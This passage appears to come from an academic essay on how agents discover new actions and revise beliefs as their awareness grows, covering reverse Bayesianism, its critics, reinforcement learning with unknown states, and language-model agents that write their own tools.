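Discovery can stop before the players have found everything. If the manager had preferred from the beginning to do the job herself, she would never have delegated or learned of the third way. Her picture of the game would have been wrong, but nothing that happened would have contradicted it. Similarly, a walker who is content with her umbrella may never look behind the door.

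Schipper's players do not plan a search for new actions. Each player does the best she can in the current round, because she would already have to be aware of future discoveries to choose the best sequence of them. Only the analyst sees the whole sequence of games. The players can be surprised, so this meets Shackle's complaint as far as they are concerned, but the analyst had to write the employee's third way into the model beforehand.

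By the end of the round, players also learn what a newly discovered outcome is worth to them. Schipper admits this can be unrealistic. Röntgen, for example, did not immediately realise that his X-rays were harmful. Schipper also did not model how behaviour settles down once discovery has ended. Tada (2022) studied players who choose a best response to the previous round, and showed that their play converges to a set of strategies that contains every best response to the strategies in it.

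### New states and the same actions

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, let the set of states grow instead of the set of actions. In their example, a spacecraft knows its home planet and then lands somewhere it did not know existed. It has no estimate of the new place's value, so it starts with the average of its estimates for the places it already knows. If these are 10, 6 and 2, the new place starts at 6, and the spacecraft revises this estimate with experience there.

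The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues needs estimates that are at least as high as the true values, because an agent who underestimates a place may abandon it too soon. The average value of the known places is a safe starting estimate for a new place only if the new place is worth no more than that. If it were worth 9, a starting value of 6 could mislead the agent. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland condition": with high probability, every unknown state is worth no more than the average known one. The condition makes the proof work, but it also removes much of the reason for exploring, since an agent who accepts it expects to find nothing better than the average of what she already has.

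They measure the agent's performance by her regret, the total reward she loses while learning compared with the best policy. (This is different from the regret in Savage's minimax rule, which compares acts within one state.) Ignoring logarithmic factors, her regret is at most of the order of

√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*,

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *T* the number of episodes and *H* the number of steps in each episode. The first two terms also appear in the bound for the algorithm they adapted, which knows all the states from the start, and the third is the price of not knowing them. When *T* is large, the bound grows with √*T*, so if the agent goes through four times as many episodes, the bound on her average loss per episode falls by about half.

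The proof also makes the strong assumption that any action in any state may lead directly to every other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 0.05 chance of error, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least about 0.004, so there can be no more than 244 states. The agent then probably sees every state within the first 100 episodes. Few real environments satisfy this assumption.

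Zhu and colleagues overstate when they call the arrival at an unknown state "completely untouched" in earlier work on reinforcement learning. Halpern and colleagues had already noted that RMAX does not need to know all the states in advance. They thought unknown states were an easier problem than unknown actions, because an agent who reaches a new state can at least try the actions she knows.

The spacecraft can land on a planet nobody had imagined, but its set of actions stays the same. The walker, by contrast, knows her weather but lacks a garment. The averaging rule would work poorly for her on its own. It would give a newly discovered jacket a starting value of 5.7, the average of the umbrella and going without. She can already get 6.0, so she would never try the jacket on.

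### Routines made of old actions

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced what reinforcement learning researchers call "options". The word is narrower there than in decision theory, so "routine" is a clearer name. A routine has a rule for where the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For example, a robot that can move one square north, south, east or west might have a routine for going to the door.

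Chandak and colleagues describe such routines as "in essence new actions", which is true of how the robot plans. With only its four basic moves, the robot has 4³ = 64 plans of three choices and can get at most three squares away. If a ten-step routine is added as a fifth choice, it has 5³ = 125 plans, some of which take it 30 squares away. To consider every 30-step plan made of basic moves, it would have to examine more than 10¹⁸ plans.

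The routine does not let the robot bring about anything new, because it could always have made the ten moves one at a time. The routine helps only because a real robot has limited computing power and might never reach the door without it.

### Tools that language models write

Many AI agents now write routines for themselves. A large language model, a program trained on text, chooses what these agents do next. According to *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), such an agent may have a library of tools, which are functions it can call. One of these may be an interpreter that runs Python programs. An agent with an interpreter and somewhere to store files can write a program, save it and run it again later.

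*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) formally defines an agent's possible actions to include requesting a new tool. The agent can also reason, use a tool its designers supplied, or use one it made earlier. The request resembles Halpern's explore action but has no discovery probability. A separate process later merges, sorts and prunes the tool library. Several earlier systems wrote a tool for one task and did not keep it, though Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built up a collection.

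Some agents described as self-evolving have a fixed set of actions. The question-answering agent in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) has three: searching Wikipedia, looking up a word in the page it found, and giving its answer. It can also consult a growing memory of earlier attempts.

Systems also differ in when they make a tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts systems that write one because the existing tools have failed with those that explore on their own initiative. The first kind is much like Simon's agent, who looks for new alternatives when the known ones are not good enough. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a powerful model makes a tool once and a cheaper model then uses it many times. Like the walker when the parcel came, the cheaper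 model gains an option it did not create.

A larger library can make an agent worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* warns that new tools can disrupt how an agent chooses among its tools, and that the agent may become more brittle if nobody checks and documents the new tools. The harm comes from choosing badly, as it may have for the handball players with long lists.

*CUAWright* (2026) gives some idea of how common toolmaking has become. Its agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, saved at least one program or similar file in 89 of the OSWorld 2 computer tasks it worked through, or 84.8 per cent. It made 776 such files and used 192 of them, about a quarter, in at least two separate commands. In one task, it had to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. It wrote a tool that combined the pictures into a single image and read everything it needed from that,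 instead of opening them one by one.

This tool was a new routine made of old actions. The agent could already run code, and it could have opened each picture separately. An interpreter will run any valid program, so every program the agent might write was already available to it, but only in the weak sense that the hooded jacket was available to someone with cloth and thread. The list of actions has grown if we count "combine the pictures" as a single action, but not if we count the commands that the agent sends to the computer. Most of the growth in the systems described here is in their stock of routines.

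An agent would gain new basic actions if someone connected it to a robot arm or gave it the password to a bank account. It could then do things that none of its earlier programs could have done. Some systems come closer to this by turning other people's code into services the agent can call, but the agent still calls them with commands it already had.

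## How beliefs change when a new act is discovered, 2013 to 2026

The learner in Innes and Lascarides's model learns about each new action from scratch. But she also has beliefs about her old actions, and a discovery might change those. On Monday the walker had opinions about going out with and without an umbrella. When she thought of the hooded jacket that night, she had to form an opinion about it and decide which of her old opinions to keep.

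Under the best-known rule, a discovery leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed this rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a 2010 working paper that they revised and published in 2013. They derive it from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities, but they define a state in an unusual way.

### States made out of acts

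Savage defined acts as functions from states to consequences. Karni and Vierø instead start with the acts the agent can perform, which they call feasible acts, and the consequences she thinks an act could have. A state then specifies which consequence each feasible act would have.

Suppose the walker cares only about whether she comes home dry or wet. With two acts and two consequences there are four states.

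| What keeps her dry | With umbrella | Without umbrella | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Dry | Dry | 0.4 |
| Only the umbrella | Dry | Wet | 0.3 |
| Neither | Wet | Wet | 0.2 |
| Only going without | Wet | Dry | 0.1 |

In the last state the umbrella itself gets her wet, perhaps because it is still full of yesterday's rain. The rows add up to a 0.7 chance of staying dry with the umbrella and a 0.5 chance without it. Each state specifies what would happen but not the cause, such as the weather.

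The jacket is a third act, so there are now 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each old state has split in two, because the jacket might or might not keep her dry. If she had instead discovered a third consequence, such as catching a fever, there would be 3 × 3 = 9 states. The four old states would not split, and there would be five new ones in which at least one of the two acts ends in a fever. In general, *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n*ᵐ states. Ten acts and six consequences give about 60 million, and an eleventh act multiplies that by six.

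In Savage's theory, the jacket added a row to the walker's table and left the columns for rain and dry weather as they were. Karni and Vierø also keep acts of Savage's kind, which they call conceivable acts. These are bets on the states, such as a ticket that pays £10 if the umbrella is the only thing that would keep her dry. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) explain that a new bet does not split the states, because anyone who knows the state also knows what the bet pays. But the old states do not settle what a new feasible act such as the jacket would do, because they were built before anyone had thought of it.

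Savage's treatment works in the special case where the agent already knows how the new act's results depend on the old states. The walker knew the jacket in the parcel from borrowing her friend's. Suppose she is certain that it will keep her dry exactly when the umbrella does. Then four of the eight new states have probability zero, and the other four match the old ones.

Most historical discoveries lack that feature. When Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, people already knew about electricity and explosions, so in Karni and Vierø's terms he had found a new act that led to old consequences. Columbus, by contrast, already knew how to sail west. He could have listed drowning, turning back and reaching India as possible consequences, but not reaching a new continent.

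### Which preferences survive a discovery

The agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory both before and after a discovery, so she has probabilities and utilities at both times. Those axioms do not connect her earlier probabilities and utilities with her later ones, so Karni and Vierø add axioms that do.

One of these, invariant risk preferences, requires her ranking of lotteries with known odds to stay the same whichever acts she is considering. On Tuesday, with the jacket in mind, she must still be indifferent between a rainy walk under the umbrella and the lottery that fixed its utility at 6. This condition preserves her utilities but does not constrain her probabilities, because the lotteries' odds are given.

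When the discovery is a new act, the probabilities carry over because of another axiom, projection consistency. Suppose there are two tickets. One gives the walker 3 units of utility if both ways of walking keep her dry, and the other gives her 4 units if only the umbrella does. On Monday they are worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she is indifferent between them. On Tuesday each ticket covers a pair of new states, since it gives the same utility whether or not the jacket would have worked. Projection consistency requires her to rank the tickets as before, so she is still indifferent, and three times the probability of the first pair must equal four times the probability of the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 4 to 3, as on Monday.

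The same argument works for any two old states. Writing *E*(*s*) for the set of new states into which the old state *s* has split, the rule is

*P*′(*E*(*s*)) / *P*′(*E*(*t*)) = *P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*),

where *P* is her probability before the discovery and *P*′ her probability after it. The four pairs cover every possibility, so their totals must add up to 1, as the old probabilities did. This means the totals are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule does not determine how she should divide any of them.

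Discovering a new consequence lowers the probabilities of the old states, all by the same proportion, because the new states must have some probability. If the walker discovers that a walk can end in a fever and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2, the old probabilities fall from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08.

Karni and Vierø also consider new links between familiar acts and familiar consequences. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but thought the bowls could not lead to the fever. In the model, they gave the states with that link a probability of zero, which is different from being unaware of them. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero,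 but the new rule can. If a doctor had given the two states he considered possible probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the states he had ruled out now get a total of 0.1, the first two probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36.

If he later learned that the link did not exist, ordinary conditioning would return his probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because conditioning the new probabilities on the old set of possibilities gives the old probabilities.

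In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that the theory of consumer choice was "particularly helpless" about new goods, because knowing all of someone's preferences among the existing goods revealed nothing about her preferences once another good appeared. Karni and Vierø quote this complaint and answer that a discovery doesn't change her attitude to risk or the relative probabilities she assigns to the old events. They also show that these relative probabilities stay the same even if she violates expected utility theory, as many people do in experiments, provided that she still acts on probabilities of some kind.

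### The number the rule leaves open

To choose among the umbrella, going without and the jacket, the walker needs to know how likely each is to keep her dry. The totals fix this probability at 0.7 for the umbrella and 0.5 for going without. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine it for the jacket, where it could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on how she divides the four pairs.

Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesian theory also takes an agent's initial probabilities from her preferences rather than supplying them. It then determines how she should revise them. Their theory likewise takes her probabilities after the discovery from her preferences, and constrains how they relate to the earlier ones. This is a fair defence if the purpose is to represent her choices, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants advice about whether to wear an untried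 jacket.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill in the missing probabilities with two assumptions. The first is that when the agent discovers the new act, she learns its chance of producing each consequence. The second is act independence, which means that the result of one act is no evidence about the results of the others. If the jacket has a 0.6 chance of keeping the walker dry whatever the old state, she divides the probability within each pair 6 to 4.

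| What keeps her dry, apart from the jacket | Total | Jacket keeps her dry | Jacket does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Only the umbrella | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Only going without | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

(Confusingly, Karni and Vierø (2012), in a draft of *Reverse Bayesianism*, had used the name "act independence" for a different axiom, based on the idea that people's preferences about their basic needs do not change.)

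The jacket's 0.6 chance of keeping her dry was an input to the calculation, not a result of act independence, and she could have compared it with the umbrella's 0.7 without dividing any pairs. The division matters when she can learn about one act by watching another. Suppose a neighbour comes home dry without an umbrella. That leaves the first and last rows, whose probabilities total 0.5, and 0.30 of that total covers the case where the jacket works. The jacket's chance of keeping her dry is still 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

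Act independence is plainly wrong for jackets. A neighbour who stayed dry without an umbrella probably met no rain, and on a day without rain a jacket will keep the walker dry too. The assumption is implausible whenever the results of the acts depend on a common cause, as all three ways of walking depend on the weather. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from a shared needle or from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. They think the assumption is reasonable for slot machines that pay out independently, and for the risks that fracking contaminates groundwater and that imported liquefied gas catches fire.

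They assume that all the acts are independent, including the old ones. The walker's original numbers violate this assumption. If the umbrella and going without were independent, the chance that both would keep her dry would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but her number is 0.4. The table requires only that the jacket be independent of the old states, so she could adopt that weaker assumption.

When even that fails, she can use a correlation. If the new act succeeds with probability *δ* and an old state has probability *p*, Chakravarty and colleagues show that the part of the old state in which the new act succeeds has probability

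*δp* + *ρ*√(*δ*(1 − *δ*)*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the new act's success and the old state. For the top row of the table, this works out as 0.24 + 0.24*ρ*. A correlation of zero gives the 0.24 already there. If she is certain that the jacket works whenever both old acts do, the correlation is 2/3, and the pair becomes 0.40 and 0.

The formula is correct, but it is hard to see how she would know the correlation without already knowing the probabilities she wants to calculate. The natural way to work it out is to consider what would result from wearing each garment in rain and in dry weather. But these weather conditions are the states from Savage's model that the new model had dropped.

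The agent also needs a source for the 0.6. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that it could come from a negligence ruling, in which a court announces a new standard of care after someone has caused an unforeseen kind of harm. The ruling settles the claim and also lets others in the same business learn about the harm and how likely it is. An earlier version of the paper, *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2020), applied the same method to a safety regulator who revises the standards for a company's activities as she becomes aware of new risks. The first person to sew a hood onto a jacket has no equivalent of the accident records that a court or regulator can use.

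The walker could also avoid settling on a single probability. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, whose work Chakravarty and colleagues describe, allow an agent to hold a set of probabilities after a discovery and judge each act by its lowest expected utility across that set. If the walker thinks the jacket's chance of keeping her dry is between 0.5 and 0.9, she treats it as 0.5 and takes the umbrella. This describes a cautious person well, but she may never try the jacket and so never find out that it works nine times in ten.

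### Discoveries that rule something out

The original form of reverse Bayesianism assumes that the agent still considers all the old states possible after discovering a new consequence. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a second paper titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, removed this assumption. They also dropped the axiom of invariant risk preferences, because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid had shown in 2018 that it followed from the other axioms.

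In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be unable to compete until next year. With it, he thinks he is equally likely to compete next month or to have to wait until next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and will certainly be unable to compete next month, and he may never compete again.

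Never competing again is a new consequence, so the discovery adds a state. It also removes one, because the drug can no longer get him back to competing next month. In one of the two remaining states he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug, and in the other the drug ends his career, so taking it can no longer help him.

Under the revised rule, only the old states that survive must keep their relative probabilities. Here only one survives, so the rule doesn't constrain how the athlete divides his probability between the two. It does constrain probabilities when several old states survive. Suppose the walker learns about fevers and, at the same time, that the "neither" state in her first table is impossible. The probabilities of the other three old states must stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1. If the states involving a fever get 0.2, the old ones get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

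An agent could also do this in two steps, first adding the new states and later conditioning to rule out some of the old ones. The probabilities can come out the same, but Karni and colleagues point out that the timing may matter. If the athlete has to decide after he hears that the drug might end his career but before he realises that it rules out next month, he may still take it.

Their theorem covers new consequences but not new acts. The model also omits the agent's reasons for ruling out a state. They give the example of the discovery of genetics, which many people, but not Lysenko and his followers in the Soviet Union, took to refute the view that organisms pass on characteristics acquired through use.

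### When a discovery is also evidence

Karni and colleagues justify the rule for surviving states by arguing that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can never prove one, only support it, so it is reasonable to drop a refuted state and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. This is not a good argument, because evidence often changes relative probabilities without refuting anything. The dark clouds outside the walker's window did not rule out a dry day, but they changed the odds of rain against dry weather from 4:6 to 7:3.

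Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, base a general objection on this. Becoming aware of a new possibility can change how two old ones compare, just as evidence can, and then there is no reason to keep the ratio of their probabilities. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then points out that his birthday is coming up and they may be planning a surprise party.

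Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the visit he gave an affair a probability of 0.2 and an innocent friendship 0.8. He put the chance of a secret visit at 0.5 if they were having an affair and 0.025 if they were friends. After the visit, the odds of an affair were 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.025, or 5 to 1. Now that he has thought of birthday parties, he realises that friends have more reason to meet in secret than he had supposed, and he raises the 0.025 to 0.125. The odds fall to 1 to 1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 5 to 1.

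A defender can answer that the man first became aware of the party, which left the odds at 5 to 1, and then learned something that changed them. This explains well why the restaurant customer switched to steak when he heard about the frog's legs. It also explains another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, in which physicists become aware of special relativity and change their minds about the speed of light, because they come to accept the theory as well as consider it.

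The reply works less well for the party. Nobody has told the man anything new about his partner or his friend, so Steele and Stefánsson object that the supposed second step would be learning with nothing to prompt it. They seem to be right. The 5 to 1 ratio he is supposed to preserve came partly from his unawareness, because it depended on his estimate of how often friends meet in secret, and he had not considered birthdays as a reason when he made it.

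A new act can have the same effect. Suppose the walker comes downstairs and sees all her neighbours' umbrellas still in the stand, although the neighbours have gone out. They listen to the forecast, so she infers that it will probably be dry. She had given rain a probability of 0.4, and she thinks the chance of a full stand is 0.2 if they expected rain and 0.8 if they did not. The odds of rain are then 0.08 to 0.48, or 1 to 6. She now remembers that people own hooded jackets. Her neighbours could have expected rain and worn those, so she raises the 0.2 to 0.5, and the odds of rain become 0.20 to 0.48, or 5 to 12. Wearing a hooded jacket is also a new option for her, and thinking of it has more than doubled her probability of rain.

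This could happen because her neighbours had already thought of the jacket, an option she had overlooked. If nobody has ever thought of a hood, hoods cannot be the reason the umbrellas are in the stand. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore somewhat safer for real inventions than for overlooked options, though an inventor may still notice something in her own idea that changes her view of the old possibilities.

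The objection also applies when possibilities are split more finely. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a person about to visit a cinema does not know whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language might be easy or difficult. The owner is a simple man who would probably choose easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Her probability of a thriller might have been 0.5 before she thought about language. If she now thinks the language is easy with probability 0.8, and gives a thriller probability 0.7 if it is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult, her probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

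One could object that she already knew about the owner, so she should have expected a thriller from the start and has only corrected careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have made the inference without the idea of difficult language.

Reverse Bayesianism might also be defended by saying that the propositions themselves have changed. Before the discovery, "the film is a thriller" did not distinguish easy thrillers from difficult ones, so perhaps it was a different proposition, and no ratio between the same two propositions has changed. The translations of Guerdjikova and colleagues give this defence some support, since they can show when an old description has no exact equivalent in the new language, but "the film is a thriller" does have one. If a proposition became a different one whenever its probability changed, reverse Bayesianism could never be wrong, and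 it would not tell anyone what to believe. Writing the whole menu into every consequence had the same effect on the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### The singer in the shower

The philosopher Anna Mahtani published a different kind of counterexample in 2021. You are staying with your friend Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob, who is a tenant of the flat, or the landlord, and you give each a probability of 1/2. The probability that the singer is a tenant is therefore 1/2. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

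Suppose that when you think of a new possibility, the probabilities of incompatible propositions must stay in the same ratio. Before you thought of another tenant besides Bob, "the landlord is singing" was as likely as "Bob is singing" and as likely as "a tenant is singing". Both ratios must stay the same, so "Bob is singing" is still exactly as likely as "a tenant is singing". This leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing.

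Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, agrees that Mahtani's example refutes the rule when it is applied to every pair of basic propositions. The example does not refute Karni and Vierø's version, which applies to complete states. Before the discovery there were two states, one with Bob in the shower and one with the landlord. If the other tenant now gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each. The probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6, as it should, because there is now another way for that to be true. The example shows that we must be careful about which ratios to preserve.

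Pettigrew also has an example against the other version. You think your friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you know nothing that favours any of the three, so you give each a probability of 1/3. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You still know nothing that favours any of the four possibilities, so you might reasonably give each 1/4. The probability that Jan is a liberal has then risen to 1/2, and the ratio of the probability of liberal to that of conservative has changed from 1:1 to 2:1.

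This reasoning has the same weakness as Chernoff's rule of treating all states as equally likely. If you next learned about two kinds of conservative, you would have to change your mind again. Still, Pettigrew needs to claim only that a person can rationally respond this way. Anyone who thinks rationality requires reverse Bayesianism has to show that this response would be irrational.

Pettigrew notes that both examples divide only some of the old possibilities. A new act in Karni and Vierø's model normally divides them all equally. Suppose the walker began by giving each of her four states a probability of 1/4. If the jacket splits each state in two and she gives each of the eight new states 1/8, every pair still totals 1/4, so there is no conflict with reverse Bayesianism. But if she is certain that the jacket will keep her dry whenever both old acts would, the first state does not split,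 and only seven states remain. If she gives each 1/7, the first state falls from 1/4 to 1/7, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 1/4.

### What remains of the rule

Steele and Stefánsson considered a weaker requirement called awareness rigidity. It says that the agent's new probabilities, supposing that the truth lies among the old possibilities, must equal her probabilities before the discovery. When the discovery only splits old possibilities, that supposition is certain to be true, so no old probability may change, and the cinema example counts against the requirement. When the discovery adds possibilities outside the old ones, Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could violate the requirement.

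They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds for two propositions when the discovery is not evidence about their relative probability. This is hard to dispute, but the agent still has to judge whether the discovery is relevant. The man with the birthday must decide for himself whether surprise parties bear on the question of an affair, and once he has, he hardly needs the rule. The rule is still a sensible default. If the walker can think of no reason why a hooded jacket should affect her opinion of umbrellas, she can keep that opinion.

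Some philosophers have given up the stronger rule, but Chloé de Canson defended it in 2024. Steele and Stefánsson take her to hold that a rational agent must entertain a catch-all, a proposition such as "or something else". Nothing would then lie outside the agent's possibilities, and every discovery would split one she already had. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could make sense of a catch-all, because she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to mean the ones left over. They also want a model of belief to leave such questions of rationality open. Catch-alls would make the theory tidier, but they would not by themselves answer the cinema example, because the discovery there already only splits old possibilities.

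Pettigrew applied six arguments for conditioning to an agent whose awareness grows, to see whether they could support a rule for discoveries. All six support conditioning on evidence, but for discoveries they support three different norms. One, which he calls Anything Goes, places no constraint on the new probabilities. Another places modest constraints on them, and a third, Conservatism, is so strict that he finds it implausible. He concluded that rationality restricts our response to a discovery much less than our response to evidence.

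One of the six, published by Peter Brown in 1976, shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent lists everything she might learn and plans which new probabilities to adopt in response to each item. When she compares how well she can expect to choose under different plans, she finds that planning to condition is best. The walker can plan this way for a cloudy sky and a clear one, but she cannot put the discovery of the hooded jacket on her list, because Popper's argument about predicting inventions also applies to planning for them.

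Some philosophers think that a given body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. Pettigrew points out that, on this view, an agent who makes a discovery should adopt the right probabilities for her evidence and her new list of possibilities, whatever her old probabilities were. She then needs no rule linking her old probabilities to her new ones, provided she knows how to find the uniquely correct probability that, for example, an untested jacket will keep out the rain.

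In some economic models, the agent instead has several probability distributions, acts on one of them, and may switch to another when her awareness grows. The man might have one distribution on which secret visits nearly always mean affairs and another on which they often have innocent explanations. The mention of a party could lead him to switch, and his odds of 5 to 1 would then fall to whatever the other distribution gives. Such a model can represent the cases that reverse Bayesianism gets wrong, but it predicts less unless it also specifies which distribution the agent will pick.

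### Testing the rule on real choices

Chakravarty and colleagues mention a 2021 working paper by Becker and colleagues, which reports an experiment whose results were consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also mention a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed in 2018 that the model does not determine what someone will choose from her feasible acts after she discovers a new consequence.

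The walker's first table shows why. Let coming home dry be worth 1, coming home wet 0 and coming home with a fever −5. Before she hears of fevers, taking the umbrella is worth 0.7 and going without is worth 0.5. Afterwards, the old states have a total probability of 0.8 and contribute 0.56 to the value of taking the umbrella and 0.40 to the value of going without. If the remaining 0.2 goes to a state in which the umbrella gives her a fever and going without keeps her dry, taking the umbrella is worth −0.44 and going without is worth 0.60. If it goes to a state in which the umbrella keeps her dry and going without gives her a fever, taking the umbrella is worth 0.76 and going without is worth −0.60. She can therefore make either choice while following the rule, so an observer who sees only whether she takes the umbrella cannot detect a violation.

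The rule is easier to test for new acts. The old states keep their total probabilities, so the umbrella must still be worth 0.7 and going without 0.5, whatever she thinks of the jacket. If thinking of the jacket makes her switch from the umbrella to going without, she has violated the rule. An experimenter can also offer bets on the old states. Karni and colleagues suggest doing this with the athlete immediately after the discovery and again after a delay. The odds he accepts each time would show whether he rules out old states at once or only later.

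It is hard to design an experiment in which volunteers discover a new option and learn nothing else. A volunteer who is told of a third option halfway through will wonder why the experimenter is mentioning it now, just as the customer drew conclusions about the kitchen from the frog's legs. If her odds on the old states then change, she may have rejected reverse Bayesianism, or followed it and also learned something about the experimenter.

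## Deciding to look for an option one cannot describe, 2013 to 2026

The rules in the last section cover what an agent should believe after a discovery, but she often suspects beforehand that there is something to discover. Suppose that on Sunday evening the walker notices that she keeps coming home either wet or with a tired arm. She thinks there is probably a better way to walk in the rain, but she has no idea what it is, and she has to decide whether to spend the evening looking for it. Economists say that such a person is aware of her unawareness, meaning that she knows her list of options is incomplete but not what is missing.

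### A column and a row for the unknown

The walker can represent her suspicion in the table with a catch-all, a placeholder such as "something I have not thought of" that has a probability or a utility but no description. Shackle's "anything else" was a catch-all with no gain or loss attached, so it could not affect the decision about the umbrella factory. "Awareness of Unawareness" (2017), by Karni and Vierø, adds "none of the above" to the agent's list of consequences and gives it a utility. With this third consequence, the walker's two acts give nine states instead of four. Her preferences determine her probabilities for these states and her utility for the consequence she cannot describe.

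Suppose coming home dry is worth 1, coming home wet is worth 0, and she dreads surprises enough to give "none of the above" −5. She has just bought a new kind of umbrella. She thinks taking it gives her a 0.66 chance of staying dry and a 0.05 chance of an outcome she cannot foresee. Without it, she thinks the chances are 0.49 and 0.01. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.66 − 0.25 = 0.41 and going without is worth 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44, so she leaves it at home, although it is more likely to keep her dry. Vierø later extended the model to choices spread over many periods.

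Steele and Stefánsson think a catch-all makes sense only if it stands for something the agent herself suspects, such as an unlisted side effect, and not for everything she has failed to think of. It is then much like "some unusual road incident", which a person might consider before cycling to work without listing specific incidents, such as a magpie swooping on her.

Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policy-maker prefers going ahead by an average of 4 units over the outcomes she can list, and gives those outcomes a total probability of 0.9. If she still decides against it, she must think that going ahead would be worse by more than 36 units if something unlisted happened, because 0.1 × 36 = 0.9 × 4. An observer who knows her probabilities can work this out from her choices, and her caution is consistent with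 maximising expected utility. The observer cannot work out her values this way if she suspects that every outcome on her list would split in two if she knew about some further property, because she then has no fully described outcome to compare with the vague ones.

These catch-alls are columns or consequences in a decision table, but a missing act has to be represented by a row. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites a 2013 work by Walker for the idea of adding to the agent's acts a proposition that stands for everything she might do but has not considered. Discovering a new act then counts as splitting this proposition into finer ones.

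The two kinds of catch-all affect her decision differently. An unknown consequence can make an act worse, as it did for the umbrella. An unknown act cannot lower the expected utility of the best thing she can do, because she can decline an act, such as taking a jacket, but not a consequence, such as a fever. So the possibility that she is missing an act is never in itself a reason against looking, though the time, effort or money that looking takes may be.

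If she values the catch-all row, "something I have not thought of", at 7 and going without an umbrella at 6, then according to the theory she should do something she has not thought of. She can't do that on Sunday evening, only look for it, so she needs a row for "look for another option" instead and has to value that.

### What she may expect of her own discoveries

Before she looks, she may have views on how a discovery would change her mind. Steele and Stefánsson proposed two principles for such views. One of them, Awareness Reflection, concerns beliefs. It applies when she predicts that between now and some later time she will only become aware of more. Her current probability for any proposition she already has in mind should then equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she may have for it later.

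To see why, suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.4 but is sure that she will give it 0.3 once she has thought of whatever she is missing. Today she considers £40 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and after the discovery she will consider £30 fair. Someone can sell her the ticket today and buy it back later, so she will lose £10 whether or not it rains.

Awareness Reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. In one of their examples, a person deciding whether to go to the beach assigns probability 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to other weather. She expects that once she identifies the other weather, she will assign either 0.6 to sunshine and 0.2 to cloud or the reverse, and she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. Her expected probabilities for sunshine and cloud are therefore both 0.4, the same as her current ones, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection.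 But she is certain that the ratio of the two will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

She does not need to foresee the discovery, so Popper's argument about predicting inventions is no obstacle. But she must be able to list the probabilities she might end up assigning to the old propositions, and be sure that nothing else, such as a mind-altering drug, will interfere with her judgment. Someone with only a vague feeling that she is missing something may be unable to list those probabilities, in which case the principle does not constrain her.

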